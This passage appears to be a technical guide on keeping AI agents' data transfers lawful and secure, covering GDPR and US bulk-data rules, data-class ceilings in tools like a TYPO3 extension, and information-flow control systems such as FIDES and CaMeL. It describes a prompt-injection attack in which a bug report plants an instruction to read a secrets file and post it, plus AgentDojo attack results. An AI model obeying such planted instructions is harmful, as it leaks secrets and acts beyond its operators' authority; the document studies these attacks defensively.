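3. **Narrow exceptions (Article 49).** The transfer fits a specific situation, such as explicit consent after a warning about the risks, or a medical emergency in which the patient cannot consent.

Under Article 48, an order from a foreign court or authority can justify a transfer only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Without such an agreement, the transfer needs another ground.

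Suppose the clinic's model host is in the United States. The Commission's 2023 adequacy decision covers only US companies that have joined a certification programme, the Data Privacy Framework, so the clinic has to check whether the host has joined. If it has not, the two can sign the standard clauses. The Court of Justice held in 2020 that the clauses alone may not be enough, because the destination country's law could override them. The clinic would have to assess that law and perhaps add protection such as encryption. If the host must read a prompt to answer it, encryption adds little protection because the host can decrypt the data.

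An agent could rarely rely on the exceptions in Article 49 for routine work. They would let a clinic send a patient's medication list to the hospital treating her if she collapsed abroad, whatever the country. As a last resort, the clinic could transfer data for a compelling interest of its own, but only if the transfer affects a limited number of people and is not repetitive, which rules out a tool that the agent calls every day. The clinic must also inform the regulator of such a transfer.

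A country's status can change suddenly. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements for the United States, in 2015 and 2020. A policy engine should therefore record both the approval and the legal ground for each recipient, so that the clinic can find and suspend every service that relied on a ground that is no longer valid. If an agent would cause a transfer without the necessary guarantees, the AEPD suggests redesigning it or choosing another type of system.

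### The US bulk-data rule

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk data, 28 CFR Part 202, is meant to keep foreign adversaries from obtaining large collections of Americans' sensitive data. When it took effect in April 2025, it listed China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as countries of concern. It also applies to "covered persons", who include foreign companies that are based in those countries or at least half owned by their governments or by other such companies, and foreign individuals who live there or work for such a government or company. The department can designate others.

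The rule combines the type of data with the number of people it describes. These are the thresholds set in 2025:

| Data type | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 US persons |
| Other human 'omic data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 US persons |
| Precise location | 1,000 US devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 US persons |
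| Personal financial data | 10,000 US persons |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as a name with a device's advertising ID | 100,000 US persons |

If a collection contains several types of data, the lowest threshold among them applies. Adding fingerprints to a set of health records would lower the threshold from 10,000 people to 1,000. Encrypting the data or removing names does not exempt it from the rule. Some data about the government has no threshold, including precise locations at listed sensitive sites.

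Above these thresholds, the rule prohibits some transactions and restricts others. A US company may not sell or license the data to a covered person, or give a covered person access to bulk human 'omic data under any kind of deal. Vendor, employment and certain investment agreements that involve other data are restricted, meaning they may go ahead only if the company follows federal security requirements. The rule exempts several activities, including ordinary financial services and some clinical research.

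A paid tool would usually come under a vendor agreement, but the security requirements are designed to stop covered persons from seeing the data in readable form. A covered company that provides translation or model hosting would struggle to comply because it has to read the text to do its job. In one Justice Department example, an AI chatbot trained on bulk health data can reproduce that data in its answers. A US company that knowingly licenses such a chatbot to covered persons can breach the prohibition even if it never sends them the original files.

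The thresholds apply to everything sent to the same recipient over 12 months, so checking each tool call separately would miss a violation. Suppose a US clinic's agent sends a medical-coding company in China the records of 300 new patients a week. The total passes the threshold for health data in week 34, when it reaches 10,200. The policy engine would have to count distinct patients for each recipient and keep the count between tasks. The deployer would also have to combine the counts from all its agents, because they share one threshold.

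A web address does not always show who owns a service. A US subsidiary of a Chinese company is not automatically a covered person, but its parent is, and the subsidiary may give the parent access. The rule applies to companies that knew or reasonably should have known about a forbidden transaction. A clinic that never asked where its provider sends prompts would have a weaker defence than one that asked and received a false answer.

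### Limits on tools and inferred data

Regulators in Spain and the UK have both considered how much an agent should be able to access. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. In the chapter on legal risks, *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO says it will set out its regulatory expectations in a later code of practice. The report therefore gives an early view of the regulator's thinking, while the UK GDPR remains the binding law.

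The ICO says an organisation cannot blame its agent. The organisation chooses whether to deploy the agent, which tools and databases it can use, and how much risk to accept. The organisation should not give an agent access to personal information just because the information might be useful later. The ICO compares this to the principle of least privilege in computer security, under which each user or program gets only the access its work requires.

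Some of the people the ICO consulted objected that an agent with too little data and too few tools could not do much. Some preferred to expand access gradually as the system proved reliable, while others wanted to give the agent more context from the start. The gradual approach fits data protection law better, because the law requires a reason for each use of personal data. However, an agent that has proved useful by giving correct answers for a month may still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

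To enforce such limits, the AEPD recommends a catalogue of approved services that records their versions, their reliability and the contexts they suit. The client can use the catalogue as a whitelist, which also blocks calls to services that the model has hallucinated. Each use of personal data would have its own maximum set of tools. The AEPD also recommends strict formats for tool arguments, checks on what tools return, and human approval for tools that could do more harm.

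The AEPD would also limit data at each step of a task. When an agent writes an email, the grammar check does not need the recipient's name, and the sending step does not need to analyse the contents. In another of its examples, an agent has to find out whether an employee is on an event's guest list. The agent could download the whole list, or it could ask the organiser about that one employee and avoid handling everyone else's data. The second design still discloses the employee's name, so the clinic would have to decide whether the organiser may know about the inquiry.

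The AEPD recommends the "Rule of 2", which engineers adapted from browser security. Under this rule, an agent should not process uncontrolled input, access sensitive information and take automatic actions all at once. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta" but covers any automatic action, not only communication with outsiders. An agent that reads incoming email and can alter patient records would break it even if the agent could not send anything. The AEPD treats the rule as a minimum for security, because an agent that follows it could still collect too much data or use inaccurate data.

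An agent can infer sensitive data, such as an employee's religion from meal requests and leave dates. The AEPD lists such inferences among the ways an agent can breach Article 9. The ICO advises organisations to assess beforehand whether an agent could infer and use special-category data. If it could, they need a valid legal ground and must tell people this could happen, or they could consider technical measures to restrict such inferences.

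Neither regulator explains how software would reliably recognise an inference. The AEPD suggests using small language models to filter data between steps, but these would have error rates like those of other classifiers. Consent is also a weak solution. The ICO notes that people need a genuine choice, such as a version of the service that works without their special-category data. It also notes that complex data flows make it harder to remove people's data when they withdraw consent.

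### Recipients chosen during a task

An agent can follow all these rules if the clinic approves its recipients in advance. The clinic collects the authorisations, contracts and transfer grounds, and the client offers the model only the tools that send data to approved recipients. The model can then choose freely among those tools. If an agreement is missing or the owner of a tool is unknown, its use should be refused.

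Web browsing does not fit this arrangement because the clinic can sign a contract with its search company but not with the operator of every page in the results. Each time the agent opens a page, the site's operator receives the requested address and whatever the agent types into forms. If the model puts a patient's name into either, the operator receives health data without a contract. The clinic could let the agent open only unmodified addresses from the search results and enter only public data in forms. The sequence of pages might still reveal some information, but much less than a name would.

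An agent may also try to create the legal relationship itself. The AEPD describes an agent that gives consent or enters into a contract on a user's behalf to gain access to a service, such as a news service. An online form might present a data-processing agreement with a button to accept it. If the agent accepted, the clinic would still not know whether the company offers the sufficient guarantees that Article 28 requires, or where it sends the data. The client should therefore block such acceptances or refer them to a person with authority to sign.

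The timing does not fit either, because DISA gives itself 30 days to consider a significant change to a service, while an agent can find and call a new MCP server within seconds. The clinic could let the agent propose a new service and continue the task without it. Staff would then check the service before adding it to the catalogue. This would be slow the first time, but later tasks could then use the service.

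The clinic must also be able to name recipients afterwards. A privacy notice may describe them by category, but the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a person who asks is normally entitled to know who actually received her data. "Websites relevant to your medication" would not be enough if the clinic could identify them. The client therefore has to log who received each tool call and whose data the call contained. That log is itself health data, so the clinic should keep it out of the model's input and away from services that may not receive the underlying records.

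## The rule that matches data classes to trust tiers

The clinic now has classes for its data, grades for its services and a set of legal limits. Its policy engine needs a rule that turns them into a yes or no for each transfer. The simplest rule puts data and services on one scale. Data d may go to service s only if:

class(d) ≤ ceiling(tier(s))

The left side is the data's position on the sensitivity ladder, and the right side is the ceiling for the service's trust tier.

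Crucible's *Trust and Classification* describes a scheme that consists of little more than this rule. Crucible is a program that lets language models work with a person's notes. The user marks each collection of notes as public (0), internal (1) or confidential (2). Untrusted model providers have a ceiling of 0, cloud providers 1 and models on the user's own machine 2. If the user tries to open a confidential journal with a cloud provider, Crucible refuses to start the session, because 2 is greater than 1. It checks again when one agent delegates work to another, so a local agent can't hand the journal to a cloud-based one.

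A conversation usually contains several pieces of data and may reach several services. The rule then has to hold for the most sensitive data and the least trusted service:

highest class in the conversation ≤ lowest ceiling among the services it can reach

This applies NIST's high-water mark to the data and the lowest-grade rule for subcontractors to the services.

### Data classes and zones in TYPO3

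TYPO3 is a content-management system for websites. The software company Netresearch makes an extension that connects TYPO3 to language models and gives the models tools, such as for searching pages and reading error logs. Netresearch's *ADR-094*, a design record from 20 July 2026, applies the matching rule to these tools.

Before then, the extension relied on lists of forbidden names, such as the names of database tables that no tool could read and of fields that looked like passwords. Every audit found another name nobody had thought of, and the developers once needed six patches in a day to extend the lists. The lists also did not depend on where the data was going. The extension offered the same 38 tools to a model on the organisation's own server and to one run by an outside company. Some of those tools returned environment variables and error messages, which can contain secrets.

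Under the new design, developers declare the class of data that each tool returns. The six classes range from public content to "secret-adjacent" data. Most tools take the class of their group, which developers set by the most sensitive result that any tool in the group could plausibly return. As a result, only seven of the extension's 46 built-in tools needed their own declaration in August 2026. The classes are part of the code, so an administrator can't lower a tool's class to get around the rule.

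Administrators place each model provider in one of four zones: local, privately hosted, external in the EU or external anywhere. Each zone has a maximum data sensitivity, and the extension withholds tools that return data above that level. A model in the least trusted zone cannot use the tools for reading source code, site configuration and server diagnostics. One configuration tool reads settings that routinely contain API keys, according to Netresearch's *Running tools*.

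The extension makes this comparison before it offers a tool to the model, because the tool's result would go to the model's host with the next request. The comparison does not cover what a tool sends elsewhere, so Netresearch limits that separately. Most groups of built-in tools cannot make outbound requests.

Netresearch considered letting each organisation fill in a table of six classes and four zones, but expected administrators to get it wrong. Each of the 24 cells would hold "allow" or "block", which gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible tables. Only 210 are consistent. In a consistent table, a provider allowed to receive one class may also receive every lower class, and a more trusted provider may receive at least as much as a less trusted one. An inconsistent table could allow a provider to receive passwords but not published web pages. With fixed ceilings, an administrator only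 chooses one of four zones for each provider and cannot create such a table.

### Fallback providers and automatic model choice

Many AI systems switch to a backup provider when the main one fails. Suppose an administrator connects a local model and adds an American provider as a fallback. If the extension checked only the local model, it would offer every tool. One tool might return a password, and if the local model then failed, the client would send the whole conversation, including the password, to the American provider.

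The extension therefore gives each run the least trusted zone among its main provider and its fallbacks. This is safe, but the local model can lose tools every day because of a backup that the system almost never uses. Netresearch expects this to surprise administrators who added a fallback only for reliability. A client could instead disable the fallback once sensitive data had entered the conversation. It would keep its tools, but some tasks would fail if the main provider failed.

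Some TYPO3 setups automatically choose a model for each call, based on criteria such as cost. An administrator can now also assign a data class to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the client sends with each request. If the chosen model's zone is not trusted enough for the prompt, the extension refuses the call, even if a permitted local model was available.

Netresearch's *ADR-155* (2026) explains why the extension refuses the request instead of picking a permitted model. Picking one would put the same rule in two parts of the program, and the two versions could diverge until one allowed what the other refused. It also wouldn't help setups with a fixed model. The administrator has to correct the criteria by hand, but the refusal message identifies the text and the zone that caused it.

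### Limits of a single ladder

The extension cannot verify where a provider runs. Netresearch acknowledges that an administrator could mark OpenAI as local, which would make every tool available to it. The declaration is still useful because someone who should know where the provider runs has to state it once, and others can check it. The clinic could require evidence for each declaration, such as a contract or attestation.

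Netresearch suggests that an administrator who disagrees with a ceiling can move the provider to another zone, but this undermines the scheme. If the administrator marks an American provider as European to regain one tool, the provider may receive everything below the higher ceiling, and the organisation has a false record of where its data goes. A documented exception for that one tool would do less damage.

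Personal data has no class of its own. A list of the website's editors is more a GDPR matter than a secret, but Netresearch puts it in the secret-adjacent class as a precaution. Only local models may receive data in that class, so a European provider with a proper data-processing contract can't receive the editors' names, although the law might allow it. Netresearch concludes that personal data needs a separate scale.

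The ladder also can't express a rule such as "editorial content, EU only". The clinic had the same problem when it tried to rank patient letters against card numbers.

### A table of classes and services

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by listing which services it has approved for which data. Stanford University staff, for example, can look up approved services by data risk class. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* tells them not to enter moderate-risk or high-risk data into outside AI tools not covered by a Stanford business associate agreement. With such a list, an organisation can approve a translation company for letters and a payment processor for card numbers without ranking one company above the other. But someone has to assess each new service for every data class, and nothing prevents inconsistent entries.

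Stanford also sorts AI systems themselves into low, moderate and high risk. These tiers count more than the data:

| Tier | Typical system | Some of the required checks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Searches or summarises low-risk data and cannot change anything | A self-deployment checklist |
| Moderate | Analyses internal business data and uses a few tools in a fixed workflow | Accuracy tests, monitoring and a way to reach a human |
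| High | Runs tools that affect sensitive data, works across systems without oversight or takes actions that are hard to reverse | Human oversight, annual review and a tested kill switch |

Considering an agent's actions as well as the class of its data helps identify risks that the data class alone doesn't cover. The clinic's opening hours are public, so any service may receive them, but an agent that can change the hours on the website could send patients to a closed building by posting the wrong ones.

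A single tier doesn't show which kind of risk a system poses. An agent that can only read HIV records and one that can irreversibly delete public web pages may both need strict controls, but the first needs limits on where data goes and the second needs approval before it acts. Stanford's wording can also place one system in two tiers. A system fits the low tier if it has "any of" several features, including a purely internal informational purpose, so an internal assistant that reads patient records could match both the low and high tiers. A clinic that copied the scheme should use the highest tier that matches.

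TYPO3's extension treats whether a tool can change something as a separate question from how sensitive the data is. In December 2026, Netresearch listed 23 tools that write or change something. All of them are disabled by default, and each call needs a person's approval, even when the data is harmless.

### Separate conditions for secrecy, category and region

The clinic can keep the ladder for secrecy and add conditions for the things it leaves out. Data d may then go to service s only if all three of these hold:

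1. level(d) ≤ ceiling(tier(s))
2. categories(d) ⊆ cleared(s)
3. regions(s) ⊆ permitted(d)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The second condition requires the clinic to have cleared the service for every category the data belongs to, such as health data or card data. The third requires that the data be allowed in every region where the service or its subcontractors can read it.

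When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result has the higher of their secrecy levels, all of their categories, and only the regions that both permit. A letter that contains health data and a card number therefore needs a recipient cleared for both categories, even if one company could receive the health data and another the card number. Any fallback provider also has to meet the secrecy, category and region requirements.

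Apache Magpie's *RFC-AI-0003* (2026) shows why one ranking would not be enough for private email. Magpie is a framework for agents that help the Apache Software Foundation's projects deal with security flaws. The agents read reports from outside researchers and internal mail from project committees. Researchers' reports can mention other people whom the security team does not need to identify, so Magpie replaces those people's identifiers with codes before the text reaches a model. Internal committee messages are private in full, so removing names would not help. An agent may fetch them only if the project has approved every model in use.

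Magpie approves local models and a few other types by default. For any other model, the project must record its address or product name, the contract that covers data location and retention, and who approved it and when. The software rejects an entry if the approval line still contains the template's placeholder text. It can't check whether the contract is adequate, but the entry makes a named person responsible for the choice. The default list was still provisional in May 2026, pending a decision by the foundation's privacy and legal officers.

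### The clinic's transfers under both rules

Suppose the clinic uses three secrecy levels: public, internal and confidential. It doesn't allow patients' letters to leave the EU. Its payment processor has passed the card industry's assessment and has a valid GDPR ground for receiving personal data in the United States.

| Data | Secrecy level | Categories | Permitted regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | Public | None | Any |
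| Doctor's published email address | Public | Personal | Any |
| Patient's letter | Confidential | Personal, health | EU |
| Card number | Confidential | Personal, card | Any |
| Unpublished accounts | Confidential | None | Any |

The clinic has graded four services:

| Service | Ceiling | Cleared for | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search company | Public | None | United States |
| Translation company | Confidential | Personal, health | EU |
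| Payment processor | Confidential | Personal, card | United States |
| Model host | Confidential | Personal, health | EU |

The ladder compares only the secrecy level with the ceiling. Here are the results for both rules:

| Data | Search company | Translation company | Payment processor | Model host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | Both allow | Both allow | Both allow | Both allow |
| Doctor's published email address | **Only the ladder allows** | Both allow | Both allow | Both allow |
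| Patient's letter | Both refuse | Both allow | **Only the ladder allows** | Both allow |
| Card number | Both refuse | **Only the ladder allows** | Both allow | **Only the ladder allows** |
| Unpublished accounts | Both refuse | Both allow | Both allow | Both allow |

The ladder allows 17 of the 20 transfers, and the three conditions allow 13. The ladder's comparison is one of the three conditions, so they never allow a transfer that the ladder blocks.

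The clinic could prevent some of the mistakes that the ladder allows by lowering ceilings, but this would also block useful transfers. If it lowered the translation company's ceiling to public, the company could no longer receive card numbers or the letters the clinic hired it to translate.

The three conditions may be too strict about the doctor's email address. Searching for an address that is already on the clinic's website seems harmless, but the clinic has not cleared the search company for any personal data. The clinic could create a category for published contact details and clear the company for only that category, once it has a lawful ground for doing so.

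Both rules would let the translation company receive the unpublished accounts, which it has no reason to see, because its ceiling is high enough and no legal category applies. The clinic needs a category of its own, such as "finance", and should clear only its accountant's service for that category. If managers want the assistant to analyse the accounts, the clinic also has to clear the model's host.

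If the model host adds an American backup with the same ceiling and clearances, the results under the ladder do not change. Under the three conditions, the assistant can no longer send patients' letters to the host, because a failure could route them to the backup, outside the EU. The clinic would have to disable the backup or use a European one.

In the doctor's original request, the patient's record has the same markings as the letter, so it may go to the European model host. A search for the names of the two drugs has a public secrecy level and no category, so it may go to the search company, as long as the model has added nothing else from the record. The translation company may receive the letter. The last step, emailing the translation to the patient, fails because her email provider has no grade, so the clinic needs to use its release procedure.

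### Defaults for data and services without labels

These results depend on complete tables, but developers forget labels and administrators add services in a hurry. The policy engine needs a default for each missing entry.

| Missing entry | Default |
|---|---|
| Class of a TYPO3 tool with no group class | The most sensitive class |
| Zone of a new TYPO3 model provider | The least trusted zone |
| Class for an MCP server in TYPO3 | The server supplies no tools |
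| Class of a text snippet in a TYPO3 prompt | No restriction |
| Label on a tool result in Microsoft Agent Framework | Untrusted and public |
| Class of a collection of notes in Crucible | Public |

The strictest default can make a tool useless. Netresearch's *ADR-116* (2026) explains that a tool from an MCP server arrives without a group, so the extension would assign it the secret-adjacent class. Only a local model could then use it, even if all it did was look up public holidays. Netresearch therefore requires an administrator to choose a class for each server. A server without a declared class supplies no tools, according to Netresearch's *MCP servers*, so nobody can accidentally inherit a lenient setting.

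The same design record describes a default that was too lenient. The extension assumed that a tool with no declared effect only reads data. This was true of the built-in tools at the time, but tools on MCP servers often change things. Netresearch now treats every tool from an outside server as one that writes.

Text snippets have a more lenient default. In August 2026, Netresearch's *ADR-144* (2026) extended the matching rule to snippets, which are reusable text that administrators add to prompts. Administrators had already been using them for months, and blocking every unclassified snippet would have broken working websites. An old snippet that contains confidential information can therefore still go to any provider until someone classifies it.

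Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has an experimental feature that labels data for both integrity and confidentiality. By default, it treats an unlabelled tool result as untrusted but public. This default fails closed on integrity, meaning that the system blocks when in doubt, but on confidentiality it allows when in doubt. Microsoft nonetheless describes the feature as secure by default and says that a forgotten label fails closed.

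Suppose a developer at the clinic adds a tool that reads patient records and forgets to label its results. The framework marks each record as untrusted and public. Once the model has read a record, any tool set to reject untrusted input won't run. But because the record is marked public, limiting the web search tool to public data won't stop the model from putting the patient's name and diagnosis into a search. The search would be blocked only if the search tool were also set to reject untrusted input.

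The clinic can change the default to the framework's most sensitive confidentiality label. Labels accumulate during a run and the strictest one applies, so one call to an unlabelled weather tool would then block every tool capped at public data for the rest of the task. The stricter default is still better for a clinic, because staff will notice a blocked search and can ask someone to add the missing label, but they may never notice that a patient's record has gone to a search company.

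### Starting in log-only mode

A new rule can break a system that people rely on, so Netresearch first released its zones in a log-only mode called "observe". In this mode, the extension recorded which tools the rule would withhold but still offered them. Microsoft's framework has a similar dry-run setting, for use until the number of false alarms is acceptable.

Netresearch changed two details within three days. At first, the extension enforced the rule only if the setting was exactly "enforce", so an administrator who typed "enforced" would have unknowingly switched the protection off. Netresearch's *ADR-113* (2026) made any value other than "observe" enforce the rule. Netresearch's *ADR-115* (2026) then made enforcement the default for new installations. The extension had originally started in log-only mode to avoid disrupting existing work, which new installations don't have.

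Existing sites were supposed to stay in log-only mode, but they only do so if an administrator runs an upgrade step in time. Netresearch's *Effective policy* warns that TYPO3 may store the new default first, after which the upgrade step no longer applies. The extension then starts withholding tools without showing users an error. Administrators should therefore check which mode is in force after an upgrade.

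Netresearch recommends that, before enforcing the rule, administrators run a representative workload in log-only mode and list each combination of setup and tool that the rule would have blocked. For each combination, they can remove an external fallback, drop the tool from that setup or change the provider's zone. The extension's dashboard combines real refusals and log-only warnings in one 30-day count, so administrators have to query the log itself before the extension deletes old entries.

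Even a careful trial can miss rare tasks. If the clinic tested its assistant in June, it might not discover until January that the rule blocks the tool for preparing the annual accounts.

Log-only mode also lets through the transfers that the rule is meant to stop. Even in this mode, Netresearch's extension withholds tools from MCP servers if they exceed the ceiling. A clinic should be stricter, because sending a real patient's record to a company it has no contract with is unlawful even during a trial. It could run the trial with invented patient records, or enforce the legal conditions from the first day and use log-only mode only for the secrecy levels.

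## Keeping labels attached when data passes through a language model

The matching rule can only check labeled data, and a language model's output arrives without a label. When the clinic's assistant fetches a patient's record, the client receives it labeled as confidential health data. The model then reads the record along with the doctor's request and a web page, and writes a search query. The client has to work out which of the restrictions on those three inputs apply to the query.

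In an ordinary program, a developer can follow a value from one variable to the next. A language model computes its output from everything in its context, so nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped a given sentence. Searching the output for copied text doesn't solve this, because the model can paraphrase or translate a diagnosis. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs.

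Under this rule, the policy engine would block even the clinic's search for two drug names, because the model took the names from the patient's record.

### Lattices and reader sets

Information-flow control, a computer security method, restricts where data may go after a program has read it. Ordinary access control only decides whether the program may read it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software to a server. Access control can let the agent read the key, and information-flow control can also ensure that the key goes only to that server.

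The method dates from the 1970s, as Girrens and Wang (2026) recount in *SPA*. Bell and LaPadula's 1973 secrecy rule bars sensitive data from flowing to anyone without clearance for it. Biba's 1977 integrity rule bars untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy input. For both, today's systems use a lattice, a mathematical structure that Dorothy Denning described in 1976.

A lattice is a set of labels with a partial order, written ⊑. If a ⊑ b, then b is at least as restrictive as a. The order is partial because some pairs of labels, such as "health data" and "card data", can't be ranked. Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. When the clinic combined a letter with a card number, it kept the higher secrecy level, both sets of categories, and only the shared regions, which is the join of the two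 labels.

The simplest lattices have two labels each:

public ⊑ secret

trusted ⊑ untrusted

"Untrusted" is the more restrictive label because fewer actions may depend on untrusted data. If the model reads a trusted, secret patient record and an untrusted, public web page, its output gets the join of the two labels:

(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

The output is more restricted than either input. Its label also matches the dangerous combination in Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to both private data and untrusted text.

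A confidentiality label can also be a set of permitted readers. The join is then the intersection of the sets, because only someone who may read both sources may read a text based on both. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has this label:

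{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the agent could reply on its own:

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

The calculation doesn't depend on the reply's content, so in the first case the agent would need approval even to tell Marco that Alex is on holiday.

Integrity labels can similarly list everyone who could have written the data. The join of two such labels is the union of their sets, because anyone who could change either source could have influenced the result.

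### How FIDES tracks and checks labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the method to agents. Their system, FIDES, adds labels to the ordinary agent loop:

1. The client labels the user's request, usually as trusted and public.
2. Each tool labels the data it returns, either as a whole or field by field.
3. When the data enters the conversation, the conversation's label becomes the join of its old label and the data's label.
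4. The model requests a tool call, which takes the conversation's label.
5. A policy engine compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the tool's policy. The client runs the call only if they comply.
6. The result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.

The model plays no part in the fifth step, so an attacker who fools the model does not change the decision.

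The policy engine mainly uses two rules. The trusted-action rule lets a consequential tool run only if no untrusted data influenced the call. The permitted-flow rule lets a tool send data only if every recipient is in the data's reader set. With only the permitted-flow rule, an attacker could still steer the agent, but the agent could send data only to people already allowed to read it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES and lets a sending tool run if it satisfies either rule. The agent can then send a document to an outsider when a user directly asks it to, but if the model has read nothing untrusted, it could also send a document to the wrong person by mistake. A clinic would be safer requiring both rules.

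With these steps alone, one email from a stranger would stop the agent from using any consequential tool. To avoid this, if a tool's result would make the conversation's label stricter, the FIDES client stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, if a user asks the agent to send her three latest emails to a colleague, the model passes the variable's name to the messaging tool, and the client fills in the text just before the call runs. The emails determine the content of the message, but not whether the agent sends it or to whom.

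The main model can't summarise emails it can't see, so FIDES has a second model with no tools, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. The main model writes a question and names the variables to read. The second model reads their contents, and the client stores its answer in a new variable with the join of their labels. A planted instruction can still corrupt the answer, for example by telling the second model to write an empty summary. But the second model can't call tools, and the main model never reads the instruction.

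Sometimes the main model needs information about the hidden data before it can choose its next step. For example, if a user wants a calendar event for any meeting request in her email, the agent has to check whether the email contains a request. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, then show the answer to the main model. The label records the type of answer, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source while rejecting free text. A yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction.

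The clinic could use this technique for its drug search by having the second model read the record and pick two names from a fixed list of 2,000 medicines. Each choice carries about 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The clinic would still have to approve sending the names, because they are part of the record, but it would know the maximum amount of information each search could disclose. Small answers also add up, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among a million, because 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million.

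FIDES does not automatically protect data from the company that hosts the model. Costa and colleagues assume that no adversary sees what the client sends to the model, so they check labels only before tool calls. They note that the client can also check labels before sending requests to the model. The clinic could treat the host as another recipient, keep patient records in variables and run the second model on its own computer. The hosted model would then plan the work without receiving any records. But in their tests, Costa and colleagues hid data only if it was untrusted, regardless of whether it was confidential, so their results don't show how well this would work.

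### A malicious bug report, label by label

The labelling feature in Microsoft Agent Framework implements FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker files a public report about a failed build and ends it with an instruction, made to look like a system message, to read a file of secrets called .env and post the contents as a comment.

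The developer has set the tool for posting comments to accept only public data, and the tool for writing files to run only if the conversation contains nothing untrusted. In this run, the client does not hide the report from the main model, and the model follows the note.

| Call | Decision | Conversation's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | Trusted, public |
| Read the bug report | Allowed | Untrusted, public |
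| Read the .env file | Allowed | Untrusted, private |
| Post a comment | Blocked because the conversation is private | Untrusted, private |
| Write a file | Blocked because the conversation is untrusted | Untrusted, private |

The policy engine keeps the secrets out of the public comment, but the client has already sent them to the model's host.

The order of the calls also matters. Before the agent opened the .env file, the conversation was untrusted but public. The comment tool in this example checks only confidentiality, so the attacker could apparently have made the agent post a false or abusive comment then. The developer could also make the tool refuse untrusted data, but the agent would then need approval to answer any report it had read directly.

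By default, Microsoft hides untrusted results from the main model. It would see only a reference to the bug report, and a second model would summarise its text.

### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted data. The planning model turns the user's request into a program, which an interpreter runs, before any tool is called. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy for checking these records. Girrens and Wang explain that such policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels cannot. The protection depends on someone writing each tool's policy correctly.

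CaMeL's planning model never receives what the tools return, so it can't revise its plan. In FIDES, as Kolluri and colleagues point out, the model can open a variable, but a stricter label then applies. Suppose the doctor asks the clinic's assistant to do everything on a to-do list that a colleague has emailed her. CaMeL would have to write its program without access to the list's contents. FIDES could open the list, but would then need approval for each consequential task.

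### The AgentDojo results of 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks and 36 attacker goals across four settings: office tools, travel, banking and Slack. They paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting and planted instructions in the data that the tools returned. The attacker knew which tools the agent had. The results are averages over five runs.

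With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21, and those attacks succeeded because the model sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions inside. With the label checks on, no attacks succeeded. The researchers had marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a real organisation would get them right.

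The checks also stopped the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. These are the shares it completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

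With the checks on, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent. It did worse on travel tasks because many of the travel tools could run on untrusted data anyway, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, its travel score rose to 68% and its average lead grew to 16 points.

Some of the failures were intentional. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. The policy engine can't distinguish these tasks from attacks, because in both cases text from an untrusted file leads to a payment.

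These results are now mostly of historical interest. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the planted instructions in 160 undefended workspace runs, whereas GPT-4o had followed 31%. With such a model, a defence that did nothing could get a perfect security score on these attacks.

### Label creep

Labels in these systems only get stricter. As an agent reads more sources during a long session, its label can become so restrictive that the agent can do almost nothing. This problem is called label creep, or label explosion.

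Suppose the clinic's assistant is working through the doctor's inbox and reads a letter that only the doctor and one patient may see. It can then write only to those two people. After it also reads another patient's letter, the reader set contains only the doctor, so the assistant can't confirm a third patient's appointment, even though the confirmation would use nothing from either letter.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more sources can't fix this. Each new source can only remove readers or lower trust, so a call that fails on either count will keep failing. They also show that a label can become stricter only a limited number of times. With 50 possible readers and two levels of trust, the limit is 50 + 2 − 1 = 51. In the doctor's inbox, two letters were enough to block every message to a patient.

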